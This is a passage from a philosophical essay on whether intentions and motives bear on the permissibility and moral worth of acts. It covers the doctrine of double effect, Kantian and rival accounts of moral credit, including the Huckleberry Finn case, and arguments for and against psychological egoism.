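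Scanlon has a more general argument that resembles Ross's about motives. He says permissibility applies only to options people can choose, and people cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan imagines a man who could save a stranger's life with only a trivial sacrifice. The man would gain nothing by it and does not see her need as a reason to help. If he cannot choose to see it as one, he has no reason he could act on, and it seems to follow that he does nothing wrong by letting her die. That is plainly false, so Scanlon's argument proves too much. McMahan adds that a defender of the doctrine need not demand admirable reasons. Someone who refrains from stealing only to stay out of prison acts permissibly, because this reason, though unimpressive, is not wrongful.

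McMahan also answers the philosopher Frances Kamm's argument about the victims. If the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the children would die in a permissible raid anyway. Kamm concludes that they cannot complain about the terror bomber's raid, since his intention makes no difference to what happens to them. McMahan replies with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. A murderer is about to kill an innocent man. A bystander could save the man by shooting the murderer, but the gun's recoil would break several of the bystander's bones, an injury serious enough that he may refuse to help. The bystander is an altruist who would normally accept the injury. But he realises that the man's organs could save several other people, so he decides to let him die. Then he notices that the murderer might damage the organs, so he shoots the innocent man in the head himself.

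Most people would say the bystander acts wrongly, even though the man would have died at about the same time and the bystander had no duty to save him. If Kamm were right that victims can object only to what makes things worse for them, this man would have no objection to the killing either. McMahan's reply succeeds against anyone who, like Kamm, thinks killing is often worse than letting die, but it will not persuade a utilitarian who rejects that distinction. It also does not refute Scanlon's account of the hospital cases, because he can say that the usefulness of a man's organs does not justify an exception to the rule against killing.

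The malicious doctor is a harder case for defenders of the doctrine, because her intention is already fixed and her patient will suffer if she does nothing. McMahan accepts that a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible kind of treatment wrong, but he denies that other people must therefore prevent it. In his example, a commander may send a competent terror bomber to destroy an important target if the only well-meaning pilot would probably miss. A hospital could likewise send the malicious doctor to the patient. This makes Thomson's example less of a problem for the doctrine, but it does not settle what the doctor herself should do.

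Cavanaugh thinks the doctor has put herself in a dilemma and will wrong the patient whether or not she injects him. He compares her to a man in Aquinas who owes alms to the poor but would give them only out of vanity. Aquinas thought such a man does wrong either way, though he can escape by giving up his vain intention. In his reply to Scanlon, Cavanaugh says a defender of the doctrine would tell someone like this to do the right deed for the wrong reason. If the same advice applies to the doctor, Cavanaugh and Thomson both want her to give the injection and disagree only about whether to call it wrong.

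FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, answers this case better. He argues that critics like Thomson misread the doctrine as making permissibility depend on a particular agent's character, and he restates it using the distinction between types of act and particular acts. For example, a defender can say that the doctrine permits a type of act, giving a dying patient pain relief that will also shorten his life, and that a particular injection of this type does not become impermissible because the doctor is malicious.

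This reply handles the doctor's case, but applying it to the bombers in the same way creates a problem. Bombing a military facility with civilian deaths as a side effect is also a permissible type of act, provided that the facility is important enough. If the terror bomber's raid counts as an act of that type, then it is permissible too. The doctrine would still forbid him to bomb a hospital with no facility beside it, but Scanlon forbids that as well. A defender could instead classify the raid by the pilot's actual aim, but then the malicious doctor's injection would count as a revenge killing, and Thomson's objection would apply again. So the reply works best if its defender gives up the claim that the two bombers differ in what they may do.

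The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disputes Scanlon's diagnosis that supporters of the doctrine of double effect confuse bad reasoning with impermissible action. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, quotes Lippert-Rasmussen's two examples. An altruistic terror bomber ignores the money she could make from her raid and kills civilians only to end the war and reduce the total number of civilian deaths. A selfish tactical bomber destroys an ammunition factory only for the money and does not care how many civilians die. The selfish bomber's reasoning seems worse, but supporters of the doctrine condemn the altruist's raid and may permit the selfish bomber's. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore argues that their judgments cannot simply come from the confusion Scanlon describes.

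This is a strong objection if Scanlon means that people condemn an act whenever they dislike how the agent reasoned. He could reply that they are responding to one specific mistake, treating civilian deaths as a justification for bombing. The altruist makes that mistake, while the selfish pilot, whose reasoning is worse overall, does not. Wołk defends Scanlon against the further charge that his explanations are ad hoc by arguing that, on Scanlon's theory, we should expect principles to have many exceptions. This defense is reasonable in general, but it does not answer Cavanaugh's question about why breaking enemy morale is not a military advantage.

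Even the successful replies show only that certain arguments against the doctrine fail, and its defenders still need to explain why intention should matter. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that what people choose shapes their character in a way that side effects do not. Thomson could accept this and say that it concerns the agent, not the act. Moschella's more promising argument is that nobody can avoid all unintended damage to important goods, since even working for an evening may take away time with friends. If morality contains any absolute prohibitions, she thinks, they can only be prohibitions on what people intend. But this gives someone who doubts that there are absolute prohibitions no reason to think intention matters.

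For most practical purposes, then, Thomson is right that people should examine their situation rather than their intentions to learn what they may do. The pilot needs to know about the target, the hospital and the alternatives. His intentions may still help him spot errors in his reasoning. If he notices that he would be disappointed to find the hospital empty, he has reason to check whether he has exaggerated the target's importance. Scanlon and McMahan could both recommend using intentions in this way.

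### What an act means to other people

Scanlon thinks that an agent's reasons can matter morally. He calls the significance they give an act, for the agent and for others, its "meaning". Suppose a man tells a friend about the collapse of his marriage. The friend listens patiently but finds the story ridiculous and plans to use it in a comic novel. In Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon says that the man may have something to complain about even if his friend never writes the book. The man thought he was confiding in someone who sympathised with him, and the conversation means something different once he learns otherwise.

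The friend may also be acting wrongly, but Scanlon thinks this is because he lets the man go on confiding in him under a false impression, when he could easily stop. If the man had said he did not mind ending up in a novel, the friend could have had the same plan without wronging him. The friend's intention matters here because of what the man assumed about it. This is a good account of betrayed confidences.

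Deliberate humiliation is a harder case for Scanlon. Lillehammer imagines someone who tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent competition threw you out in the preliminary round. The story is true and would have come out eventually, but he tells it only to humiliate you. He need not have deceived you about his attitude, and you may be so used to his bullying that you hardly care. Lillehammer thinks the bully still acts wrongly, and that describing his act as an attempt to humiliate you is enough to explain why.

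Scanlon could say that the remark is wrong because it exploits someone's vulnerability, or that the intention matters because it shows that the speaker is a bully who is likely to do worse. These explanations seem incomplete, because they treat the cruelty of the remark as incidental to what is wrong with it. A friend who tells the same story because she thinks you will laugh may be tactless, but she has not tried to humiliate you. So there is a reasonable case that intention sometimes helps to make an act wrong, even if it does not explain the difference between the bombers.

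### Directing the intention

If intention can matter to permissibility, people have an incentive to describe their intentions favourably. Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, attacked this practice in the seventh of his *Provincial Letters* (1656). In this satire, a Jesuit priest explains how his order's experts on cases of conscience "direct the intention" towards a permissible object to excuse conduct that the Church forbids. On their view, a man who has been slapped may pursue his attacker with a sword if he intends to protect his honour rather than take revenge. Although duelling is forbidden, a man who has been challenged may walk to the appointed field and defend himself if his challenger happens to attack him there.

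Pascal was a hostile critic who chose his examples to make the Jesuits look ridiculous, and the traditional doctrine does not support all of them. The man with the sword still intends to wound his attacker as a means of protecting his honour, so he fails the third condition. Honour is also unlikely to be worth a life, so he fails the fourth. The duellist is a harder case because he has divided the duel into a walk and an act of self-defence, each of which sounds innocent. The donor who robbed her employees' pension fund could similarly say that she intended only to move some money and build a ward, and that her employees' poverty was a side effect.

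Some harms are so close to what the agent intends that calling them side effects seems evasive. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear solution to it. Moschella counts as intended only what belongs to a person's "proposal for action", meaning the end and the means the person thinks necessary to achieve it. If someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track, she says, the pusher intends to stop the trolley with the man's body but does not intend the man's death. She still condemns the push, because it is unfair to force this on the man. But if the push is wrong because it is unfair, the pusher's denial that he intended a death does not matter. The donor's employees could likewise tell the donor that she had no right to take their money, whatever she intended.

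When a verdict does depend on intention, it depends on the plan the person was actually following. Moschella says that people have failed if they do not achieve what they intend. If the hospital had been empty, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, while the tactical bomber would have been relieved. This difference does not depend on what either pilot says to himself in the cockpit or tells anyone who asks. Observers can also misjudge intention, since they are more likely to call a harm intentional when they disapprove of it. But neither their opinion nor the pilot's report changes the plan. If the terror bomber writes in his log that he was aiming at the facility, he has still killed the children on purpose. If the tactical bomber later boasts that he was aiming at the hospital, he has told a repulsive lie, but his raid was still not a terror bombing.

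## What motive does a right act need to earn its agent credit?

Thomson thinks the doctor who hates her patient may give him the injection, but hardly anyone would admire her for it. Philosophers who disagree about whether motives and intentions affect permissibility mostly agree that motives affect moral worth, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. Even Mill, a utilitarian, accepted this. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly compares two equal gifts to Oxfam, one made out of compassion and the other purely at an accountant's urging, and says that the donors do not deserve the same praise. Philosophers disagree about which motives earn credit, and much of that debate goes back to two of Kant's examples.

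Kant's *Groundwork* (1785), excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, describes a shopkeeper who could overcharge inexperienced customers but charges everyone the same price, only because it is good for business. Kant thinks the shopkeeper does his duty but earns no moral worth, and few people disagree. Kant's other example is a person so sympathetic by nature that he enjoys making people happy, with no thought of vanity or self-interest. Kant says that this kindness deserves "praise and encouragement, but not high esteem", and that it has no true moral worth either, which many readers find harsh.

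Kant argues that both men act from inclination, meaning a desire they happen to have, and not from duty. Inclinations lead to right acts only when circumstances are favourable. The shopkeeper would presumably overcharge if that became more profitable. The philosopher Barbara Herman argued that the sympathetic man has the same problem, though he seems more reliable. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow 2018) discusses a version of her example in which someone sees an artist struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and rushes to help. A person who only wants to be helpful might do the same for a thief. Kant then imagines that grief has destroyed the sympathetic man's feeling for others, and that he helps anyway because it is his duty. Kant says the man's act has genuine moral worth only in this case.

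This can sound as if Kant wanted people to dislike helping each other. Velleman, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork*, argues that he did not. Kant calls moral worth "incomparably the highest" value, and Velleman compares it with the value that children have for their parents, who cherish each child as special and refuse to rank them. So Kant isn't saying that a reluctant kindness is better than a cheerful one. He discusses reluctant people because, when someone acts against all his inclinations, only duty is left to explain what he does. Many of Kant's present-day followers also accept that an act can have moral worth when the agent wants to do it, provided that duty moves him too. Even so, if the sympathetic man truthfully said that he helped just because he likes to see people happy, Kant would take this as a reason to withhold esteem. (Kant also doubted that anyone could be certain of having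 acted from duty.)

In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker gave what is now the standard objection. In his example, you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when a friend comes to see you again. You thank him warmly, and he says that he is only doing his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but as you talk, you realise that he really did come out of duty, and not because he likes you or because you are friends.

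Most people would be disappointed in this visitor and might conclude that duty is the wrong motive. Another philosopher, Michael Smith, came close to that view. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) quotes a passage in which Smith says that good people care directly about such things as honesty, justice and their friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing what is right is "a fetish or moral vice".

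Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, replies that critics of duty have relied on badly matched cases. They compare someone who wants to do right but has false moral beliefs with someone who cares about fairness, say, and understands it well. Stocker's example has a similar fault, because his visitor is both dutiful and indifferent to you. Suppose two friends are equally fond of you and equally tired after work. One visits because you will be lonely, and the other because he thinks it would be wrong to leave you alone all evening. The second friend does not obviously deserve less credit. Stocker's visitor shows that a friend whose only motive is duty lacks something important, but that is compatible with duty earning credit.

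### Because it is right, or because of what makes it right

The main modern accounts of moral worth disagree about what must motivate the agent. Kantian accounts require the agent to act because the act is right. In a version that Tal and Tierney quote, Paulina Sliwa holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent is motivated by a concern for doing what is right and by the knowledge that this act is the right thing to do.

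On Johnson King's view, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent was trying to act rightly and succeeded, or, as she later put it, deliberately did the right thing. She does not require knowledge. Trying to act rightly involves wanting to do what is right for its own sake, thinking about what that is, and doing what one takes to be right because it is right.

Arpaly and Markovits think the agent must respond instead to the features that make the act right. Arpaly holds that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the relevant moral reasons, and more praise the stronger the moral concern that led her to act. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends a similar condition, the coincident reasons thesis, which says that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the normative reasons that morally justify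 it. The agent must also care about those reasons for their own sake, which rules out the rescuer who enters the burning house only for the reward.

These accounts can differ over who earns credit because rightness is not one of the features that make an act right. Pulling a drowning child out of the water is right because she would otherwise die, and saying that it is right doesn't explain why. So a rescuer who thinks only about the child can meet Arpaly's condition without meeting Sliwa's, and one who thinks only about doing right may meet only Sliwa's.

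Arpaly uses an extremist named Ron to show that wanting to do right is not enough. Ron would like to kill Tamara, and he sees nothing wrong with killing in general. He spares her because he wants to do the right thing and believes it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew. He earns no credit, since Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he should spare her. Sliwa can agree, because a belief that rests on such a principle is hardly knowledge, even when it is true. Ron's case is harder for Johnson King to explain, because she requires only that he believe he is doing right. According to Tal and Tierney, she thinks that doing something deliberately takes effort and skill, so she could say that Ron's moral thinking is too poor for his success to count. But it is hard to explain what is wrong with his thinking without mentioning his failure to see the reasons that Arpaly cares about.

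Johnson King argues against giving right-making features a special status. An act may be right because it is fair, and fair because, for instance, it gives resources to the people who need them most. Arpaly and Markovits have to explain why credit should depend on features at one particular level of this hierarchy. Someone who wants to be fair can also be mistaken about what fairness requires, just as someone who wants to do right can be mistaken about what is right. This makes it hard to argue that a concern for rightness is an especially risky motive, but it does not show that anyone needs that concern to earn credit.

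Markovits thinks her account also counts against utilitarianism, because combining the two has implausible implications. One might be that ordinary rescuers earn no credit. If a rescue is right because it produces the most happiness overall, then someone who dives in thinking only of the child is not acting for the reason that makes the rescue right.

### Huckleberry Finn

Both sides test their accounts on Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from a slave-owning society, travels on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. He looks for a loophole and can't find one, so he decides to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he lies to the slave catchers instead. He concludes that he is weak-willed and may as well stay bad, since being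 good is so hard.

Whether Huck deserves credit for not betraying Jim depends partly on why he couldn't do it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett read him as merely soft-hearted, a boy who can't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that such an automatic reaction would earn him no credit, just as people earn none for liking animals with big eyes. But she thinks the story can be read another way. Jim shares Huck's language, ignorance and superstitions, and Huck gradually comes to treat him as a friend, once even apologising to him, to his own surprise. If Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person, then he acts for the reason that makes helping Jim right, although it never occurs to him that it is right.

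On this reading, anyone who relied on Huck's self-report would misjudge him. If asked, he would have sincerely said that he did wrong because he was too weak to do his duty. Arpaly would say that he did right for a good reason and deserves credit for it. She thinks people like Huck are common. One of her examples is a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* in people's faces and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates.

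Under Sliwa's condition, Huck's act has no moral worth, because he believes it is wrong and so does not know that it is right. This does not rule out credit for something else. Isserow explains how Sliwa treats Peter, who does his best to choose a good charity but gives to one that makes a famine worse. Peter earns no credit for giving to that charity, but he can earn some for giving away part of his income and for following expert advice, because he knew those things were right. This approach is harder to apply to Huck's loyalty to his friend. Huck believes in loyalty, but he also believes that Miss Watson's property rights outweigh it, so he would not know that it was right to be loyal on this occasion.

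In a passage that Tal and Tierney quote, Johnson King says that Huck's care for Jim is a praiseworthy trait and leads him to do the right thing. But she thinks he does it by accident, and that nobody is praiseworthy for what they do by accident. Her view explains why readers like Huck even if his act has no moral worth, but it seems to leave out part of what they admire. Suppose another boy cared about Jim just as much but was asleep when the slave catchers came. Most readers would want to praise Huck for something the other boy did not do.

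Cunningham, in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, objects that accounts like Arpaly's give credit to people who make serious moral mistakes. Arpaly accepts that Huck would be a better person without his appalling convictions, and on her account some such people earn little credit because their concern is too weak. Joseph Goebbels complained of attacks of "weakness of will" in which he pitied the victims of the Nazi regime. Arpaly imagines that he once gave in to this pity at the end of a tiring day and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, she thinks he deserves hardly any praise, because he usually overcame his compassion with ease. Huck's concern for Jim was strong enough to make him act against his convictions when he was neither tired nor drunk.

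### Doing the right thing by accident

Johnson King's verdict on Huck relies on the idea, accepted by almost everyone in this debate, that an act has moral worth only if it is no accident that the agent did the right thing. They also agree that Kant's shopkeeper fails this test but disagree about why.

Arpaly rejects the explanation that the shopkeeper earns no credit because he could easily have done wrong. She argues that he would earn no more credit in a world where an invisible hand ensured that the profit motive always led to honest prices. She compares him with someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal. The scandal that attracts this reader has nothing to do with what makes the novel great, just as the profit that attracts the shopkeeper to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right.

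Many Kantians also want some assurance that the agent's motive would not have led her to do wrong in other circumstances. Isserow argues that this demand creates difficulties for both kinds of account. Sliwa imagines Jean, who gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to spare the friend great embarrassment. Jean acts for a reason that makes her act right, but Sliwa asks what she would have done if the only way to spare her friend embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. Arpaly or Markovits could reply that Jean earns credit only if she would have refused to kill him. Her credit would then depend on situations that never arose, which seems unfair. Markovits describes a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers. She deserves praise, even if she would have saved her dog instead had it been in danger.

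Sliwa's knowledge condition seems to avoid this problem. Someone who knows that an act is right could not easily have been wrong about it, so her success is no accident, and we need not ask how she would have behaved in other circumstances. Isserow objects that knowledge is too much to demand. John sees a child drowning in the sea. He has a duty to save her but is unsure of it, because he wonders whether a rescue would violate duties he owes himself. He reasonably thinks it slightly more likely than not that he ought to save her, so he jumps in and brings her back. He did not know that this was right, so on Sliwa's account his act has no moral worth. Sliwa could try praising John for lesser acts, as she does with Peter, but it would be odd to praise him for swimming towards the child and not for saving her.

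John's case is a good reason to drop the knowledge requirement. It does not count against Johnson King's view, because John was clearly trying to do right.

Isserow's own proposal starts from two remarks that a bystander might make to a woman who has just saved her poodle from dangerous rapids. "You wouldn't have jumped in if no one had been watching" gives us a reason to think less of the rescue, but "You wouldn't have jumped in for a Great Dane" does not, even if it is true. On Isserow's account, facts about what someone would have done matter only as evidence of what actually moved her. The first remark suggests that the woman wanted applause, while the second casts no doubt on her concern for the poodle.

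Isserow holds that a right act is no accident if the agent does it competently and out of concern for its rightness or for the features that make it right. Cara fails the competence requirement because she wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief, so she decides by flipping a coin. Competence requires justified beliefs about the act but not knowledge, so John qualifies.

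This result is sensible in both cases. Huck's case is less clear because he thinks he ought to turn Jim in. His time with Jim gave him good grounds for thinking otherwise, so his credit depends on whether he needed to draw that conclusion or only to have grounds for it.

### When either motive would have been enough

Many people who do the right thing have several motives. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, describes a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help her career and to relieve suffering. If either motive would have been enough on its own, philosophers call the act overdetermined. If the politician says she came to help people, her statement is true but incomplete.

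Denying credit for every act of this kind is too strict. If a man helps a friend move house because he promised to and also because he enjoys it, he still deserves credit. Readers have often attributed the strict view to Kant, but the University of Notre Dame's editors think he would give credit to the extent that the person acted from duty. The opposite view gives credit whenever at least one motive is good. Fearnley thinks Arpaly's and Markovits's accounts imply this, although Markovits suggests in a footnote that the agent must be "fully motivated" by the reasons that justify the act. Fearnley worries that the politician's two motives may have favored the same act only by luck.

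A natural test is whether the politician would still have gone to the food bank without one of her motives, for instance if the newspapers had taken no interest. Herman proposed a harsher test, which is whether she would still have gone if her motives had conflicted. In Fearnley's version, the politician learns on the day of the visit that the press plans to call her a hypocrite, because her own welfare reforms sent people to food banks. If she would then have stayed at home, Herman would suspect that she did right only because it happened to suit her career.

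These tests measure different things. If either motive was enough without the other, the politician would have gone without any publicity, so she passes the test of absence by definition. The test of conflict shows how much she would have sacrificed. Most people would fail it if the sacrifice were large enough, and someone who would give up an afternoon but not a career may still care about hungry people. Fearnley defends the harsher test by pointing out that the politician treats her career as a reason for or against volunteering, so it is fair to ask what she would do when that reason counts against it. This could justify giving her less credit, but not denying her credit altogether. Admitting to both motives would not show that her concern was fake, however voters might react.

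The test of absence can also fail, because a good motive may have been strong enough to produce an act without playing any part in it. The hospital donor had cared about sick children for years, but she signed because of the opening ceremony. She might have signed without a ceremony if she had stopped to think about the children, but concern for them was still not her motive on the day.

A person can also fail the test yet deserve some credit. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to take calculus but fears she isn't good enough. When she finds that calculus would satisfy a degree requirement, she takes it and is thankful for the push. She would not have taken it otherwise, but it would be unjust of her professor to treat her like a classmate who came only because he had to. Similarly, a nervous person might volunteer at the food bank only once her employer offers a day off for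 it, and still do it to help hungry people.

Fearnley proposes giving an agent credit when they acted for the right reasons and would also have done so in a range of normal circumstances. The wider the range, the more credit the agent deserves. Without the restriction to normal circumstances, Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity, might lose credit because she would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start.

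Fearnley also uses the proposal against Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who measure credit by the strength of the good desire an act displays. Two colleagues, Kirke and Lola, each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Kirke paces for hours before his desire to do good, with a strength of 50, overcomes his desire to keep the money, with a strength of 49. Lola's desire to do good has a strength of only 40, but she feels no temptation and gives at once. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to give Kirke more credit, and Fearnley thinks this penalises Lola for not being tempted. Yet on these figures Lola would have kept the money if she had felt Kirke's temptation. Fearnley therefore has to treat that much temptation as abnormal for Lola, and it is not obvious why being that tempted by a £500 bonus would be abnormal.

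### Blame for wrong acts

Motives also affect how much blame people deserve when they do wrong. Arpaly imagines that Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If she comes from a place where everyone says "shut up" and nobody minds, she hurt him by accident. If she was letting off steam after a long day, she deserves blame for ignoring his feelings. She deserves more blame if she enjoys making people suffer and wanted to hurt him. Arpaly calls this last motive ill will and distinguishes it from a mere lack of good will.

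Tal and Tierney use similar cases to argue that both sides of the debate about credit are partly right. Cecile, Sebastian and Isabelle each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing that this is wrong. Cecile and Sebastian don't want to do wrong, but Cecile gives in to her desire to be the centre of attention, and Sebastian gives in to a desire to humiliate his friend. Isabelle wants attention too, and she also wants to do something wrong.

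Tal and Tierney think Sebastian and Isabelle each deserve more blame than Cecile. Sebastian deserves more because of what attracts him to the act, and Isabelle because the act's wrongness itself attracts her. So both kinds of motive affect blame, and Tal and Tierney infer that both can affect credit too, a claim they call Dual Pertinence. If Cecile says, sincerely and accurately, that she only wanted attention, her friend has reason to blame her less than Sebastian, though not to excuse her.

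A critic could say that Sebastian and Isabelle are worse people than Cecile but no more to blame for what they did. Tal and Tierney admit this is hard to rule out, so they also argue from their opponents' own premises. Arpaly describes ill will as a response to reasons that by their nature conflict with morality, and "because it is wrong" is surely such a reason. Johnson King thinks deliberate action takes skill, and skill depends on noticing particular features. An expert baker adds cinnamon to banana bread because it will make the flavour more complex, while a novice adds it because the recipe says so. Similarly, someone who notices what makes acts right will be more skilled at acting rightly than someone who merely wants to.

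The inference from blame to credit is less secure, because people can deserve blame for harm they did not intend but rarely earn credit for benefits they did not intend. In a pair of stories by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. He deserves blame if the programme harms the environment but no credit if it helps, although his stated motive is the same in both stories. Tal and Tierney reply that Arpaly can explain both verdicts by the chairman's indifference to the environment. They also claim only that both kinds of motive can affect credit, which can be true even if credit and blame have different requirements.

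Some people do wrong partly from a good motive. Arpaly discusses Hans Miklas, a Klaus Mann character who joins the Nazi party while it is still a fringe group. Hatred and frustration attract him, but so does a desire for social justice. When the Nazis take power and injustice gets worse, he publicly denounces them, knowing that this will destroy him. His denunciation is better evidence of a real concern for justice than anything he could have said when he joined, and Arpaly thinks it shows that his motives were mixed from the start. His desire for justice does not make joining the party any less wrong.

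### Caring and trying

By December 2025, Johnson King was defending a view that includes both kinds of motive. In an interview about her book on praiseworthiness for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, she says that people are fundamentally praiseworthy both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. She links caring with the Humean tradition, which locates a person's will in their desires, and trying with the Kantian tradition. She says people can also earn "extra credit" when they deliberately do good things by putting what they care about into practice, as long as the caring and the trying are themselves praiseworthy. She treats moral worth as a special case of this extra credit.

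She calls this "The Partial Credit Approach", because people don't have to be perfect to be praiseworthy. Peter could get credit for caring about famine and for trying to relieve it, even though his gift did harm. Stocker's visitor could get credit for trying to do the right thing, while lacking the affection you hoped for. Huck would get credit for caring about Jim, but no extra credit for helping him if Johnson King still thinks Huck did right by accident.

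This approach handles most of the disputed cases better than accounts that make all credit depend on a single kind of motive. It still has trouble with Huck, who not only cared about Jim but acted on that concern, at some risk to himself, when he could have handed Jim over. Arpaly seems right that Huck deserves credit for this, whatever he believed about his duty.

Suppose the hospital donor says she gave because sick children needed a ward. If that is true, and she cared about the children for their own sake, Arpaly and Markovits can give her credit without asking whether she also thought giving was right. Sliwa and Johnson King would want to know that too, and she has not said.

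## Does anyone act from altruism?

On Arpaly's and Markovits's accounts, the hospital donor earns credit only if she cared about the children for their own sake. Psychological egoists would deny that she did, because they think people ultimately act only for their own good. If they are right, she earns no credit on these accounts, however sincere her statement was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that if people always act for their own good, they never act from duty in Kant's sense, so on his account no act has ever had moral worth. Egoism threatens judgments about permissibility much less, since Mill and Ross both thought that people can do what is right from self-interest.

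Egoism is the claim that every ultimate desire is self-interested, so a single exception would refute it, but the exception need not be altruistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a madman wants a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral. He wants this for its own sake, and might provide in his will for it to happen after his death. If such a man exists, egoism is false, but his existence is no reason to think that anyone cares about other people.

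### Hobbes and the beggar

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". His friend John Aubrey tells in *Brief Lives* how Hobbes once gave sixpence to an infirm old man begging in the Strand. A clergyman asked whether he would have done so if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said he would, because the old man's misery pained him, and the alms relieved them both.

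An egoist could defend this explanation by arguing that Hobbes gave because he wanted to, so he was satisfying his own desire, and that he felt better afterwards. If someone doubted that Hobbes was after relief, the egoist could suggest some other gain, such as the clergyman's good opinion.

The argument from desire is the weakest. Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), accepted that all of a man's desires are his own, but denied that this makes them all self-love. A man may ruin himself to take revenge on an enemy or to help a friend. If we call these acts self-love, we will need new words to distinguish them from acts coolly calculated to benefit oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism makes the same point with two soldiers. One throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and the other pushes someone else onto it. Both do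 what they most want, but only the second is selfish.

Butler's answer to the argument from pleasure is more famous. He thought people enjoy eating food, but not swallowing a stone, because they have an appetite for food. Pleasure therefore presupposes a desire for something other than pleasure. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg applied this to a story about Abraham Lincoln in *Psychological Egoism*, an essay he first wrote for his students in 1958. Lincoln stops a coach to rescue some piglets from drowning, then insists that he was being selfish because he would have had no peace of mind if he had left them. Feinberg replies that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs. Concluding that Lincoln was seeking peace of mind because he gained it is like concluding that an ocean liner crosses the Atlantic in order to burn coal, a comparison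 Feinberg takes from William James.

This reply shows that a person can enjoy helping without helping for the enjoyment, but it doesn't refute egoism. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out in 1998 that the desire Butler identifies may itself be instrumental. Someone might want food only because he wants the pleasure of eating it. Lincoln's relief may not have come from satisfying a concern for the pigs, either. A man who stops a car alarm feels relieved because the noise was unpleasant, even if he cares nothing about the car, and the sow's squealing may have affected Lincoln in the same way. Hobbes explained his almsgiving similarly.

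### Can an egoist always suppose a hidden gain?

*Altruism: Myth or Reality?*, an article in the magazine In-Mind, suggests that even a soldier who throws himself on a grenade may want to escape the shame of letting others die, or hope for admiration or a reward in the afterlife. Egoists can add that people often deceive themselves about their motives. Feinberg agrees, but says it would take a great deal of evidence to show that people deceive themselves every time they think they are acting for someone else.

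Feinberg also argues that an egoist who allows nothing to count as evidence against the theory is no longer making a claim about the world. As Hauptli (2013) summarises the argument in *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*, some acts are unselfish on the ordinary meaning of "selfish". An egoist who insists that no possible act could be unselfish must have changed the word's meaning to something like "motivated", so he is claiming only that all motivated acts are motivated. We would still have to distinguish the motivated acts that aim at other people's good from those that don't.

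Feinberg argues in part that "selfish" has no meaning unless it contrasts with "unselfish". Hauptli doubts this, and cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie's remark that everything could be red, though people would then not notice redness or have a word for it. Similarly, everyone could be self-interested. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that egoists can say what would prove them wrong, namely an ultimate desire for something other than one's own good. So Feinberg's objection works against people who defend egoism by inventing a new gain for each counterexample, but egoism is a meaningful claim that could be true.

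None of these replies shows that altruism occurs. Some eighteenth-century philosophers thought it too obvious to need showing. David Hume asked what self-interest could move a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies. Francis Hutcheson said that any honest farmer will tell you he loves his children with no thought of his own good. But the farmer's statement is a self-report, and egoists already accept that people say such things sincerely. Other people have looked into their own minds and reported only self-interested motives, so introspection can't settle the matter for everyone.

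### Where concern for others comes from

Bentham and others have noticed that parents teach children to be kind by rewarding and punishing them. An egoist might infer that people care about others only for what they get out of it. But the psychologist Felix Warneken and his colleagues found that 18-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. There is some evidence that rewarding children for this makes them less keen to help. Children of this age are also young to be worrying about their reputations. However, their parents may have rewarded them for helping in the past, so these studies cannot rule out an egoistic explanation.

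How a desire began doesn't determine what it is for, though. A girl whose parents paid her to practise the piano may grow up to love playing for its own sake. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz accept that a desire for others' good has a "taint" of egoism if people acquired it through rewards, but still count it as a kind of altruism. The same distinction applies to evolution. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it reduces an organism's own fitness, roughly its number of descendants, and increases another's. A mother who looks after her baby usually increases her own fitness, so she is not an altruist in the biological sense, but she may still want the baby to be well for its own sake.

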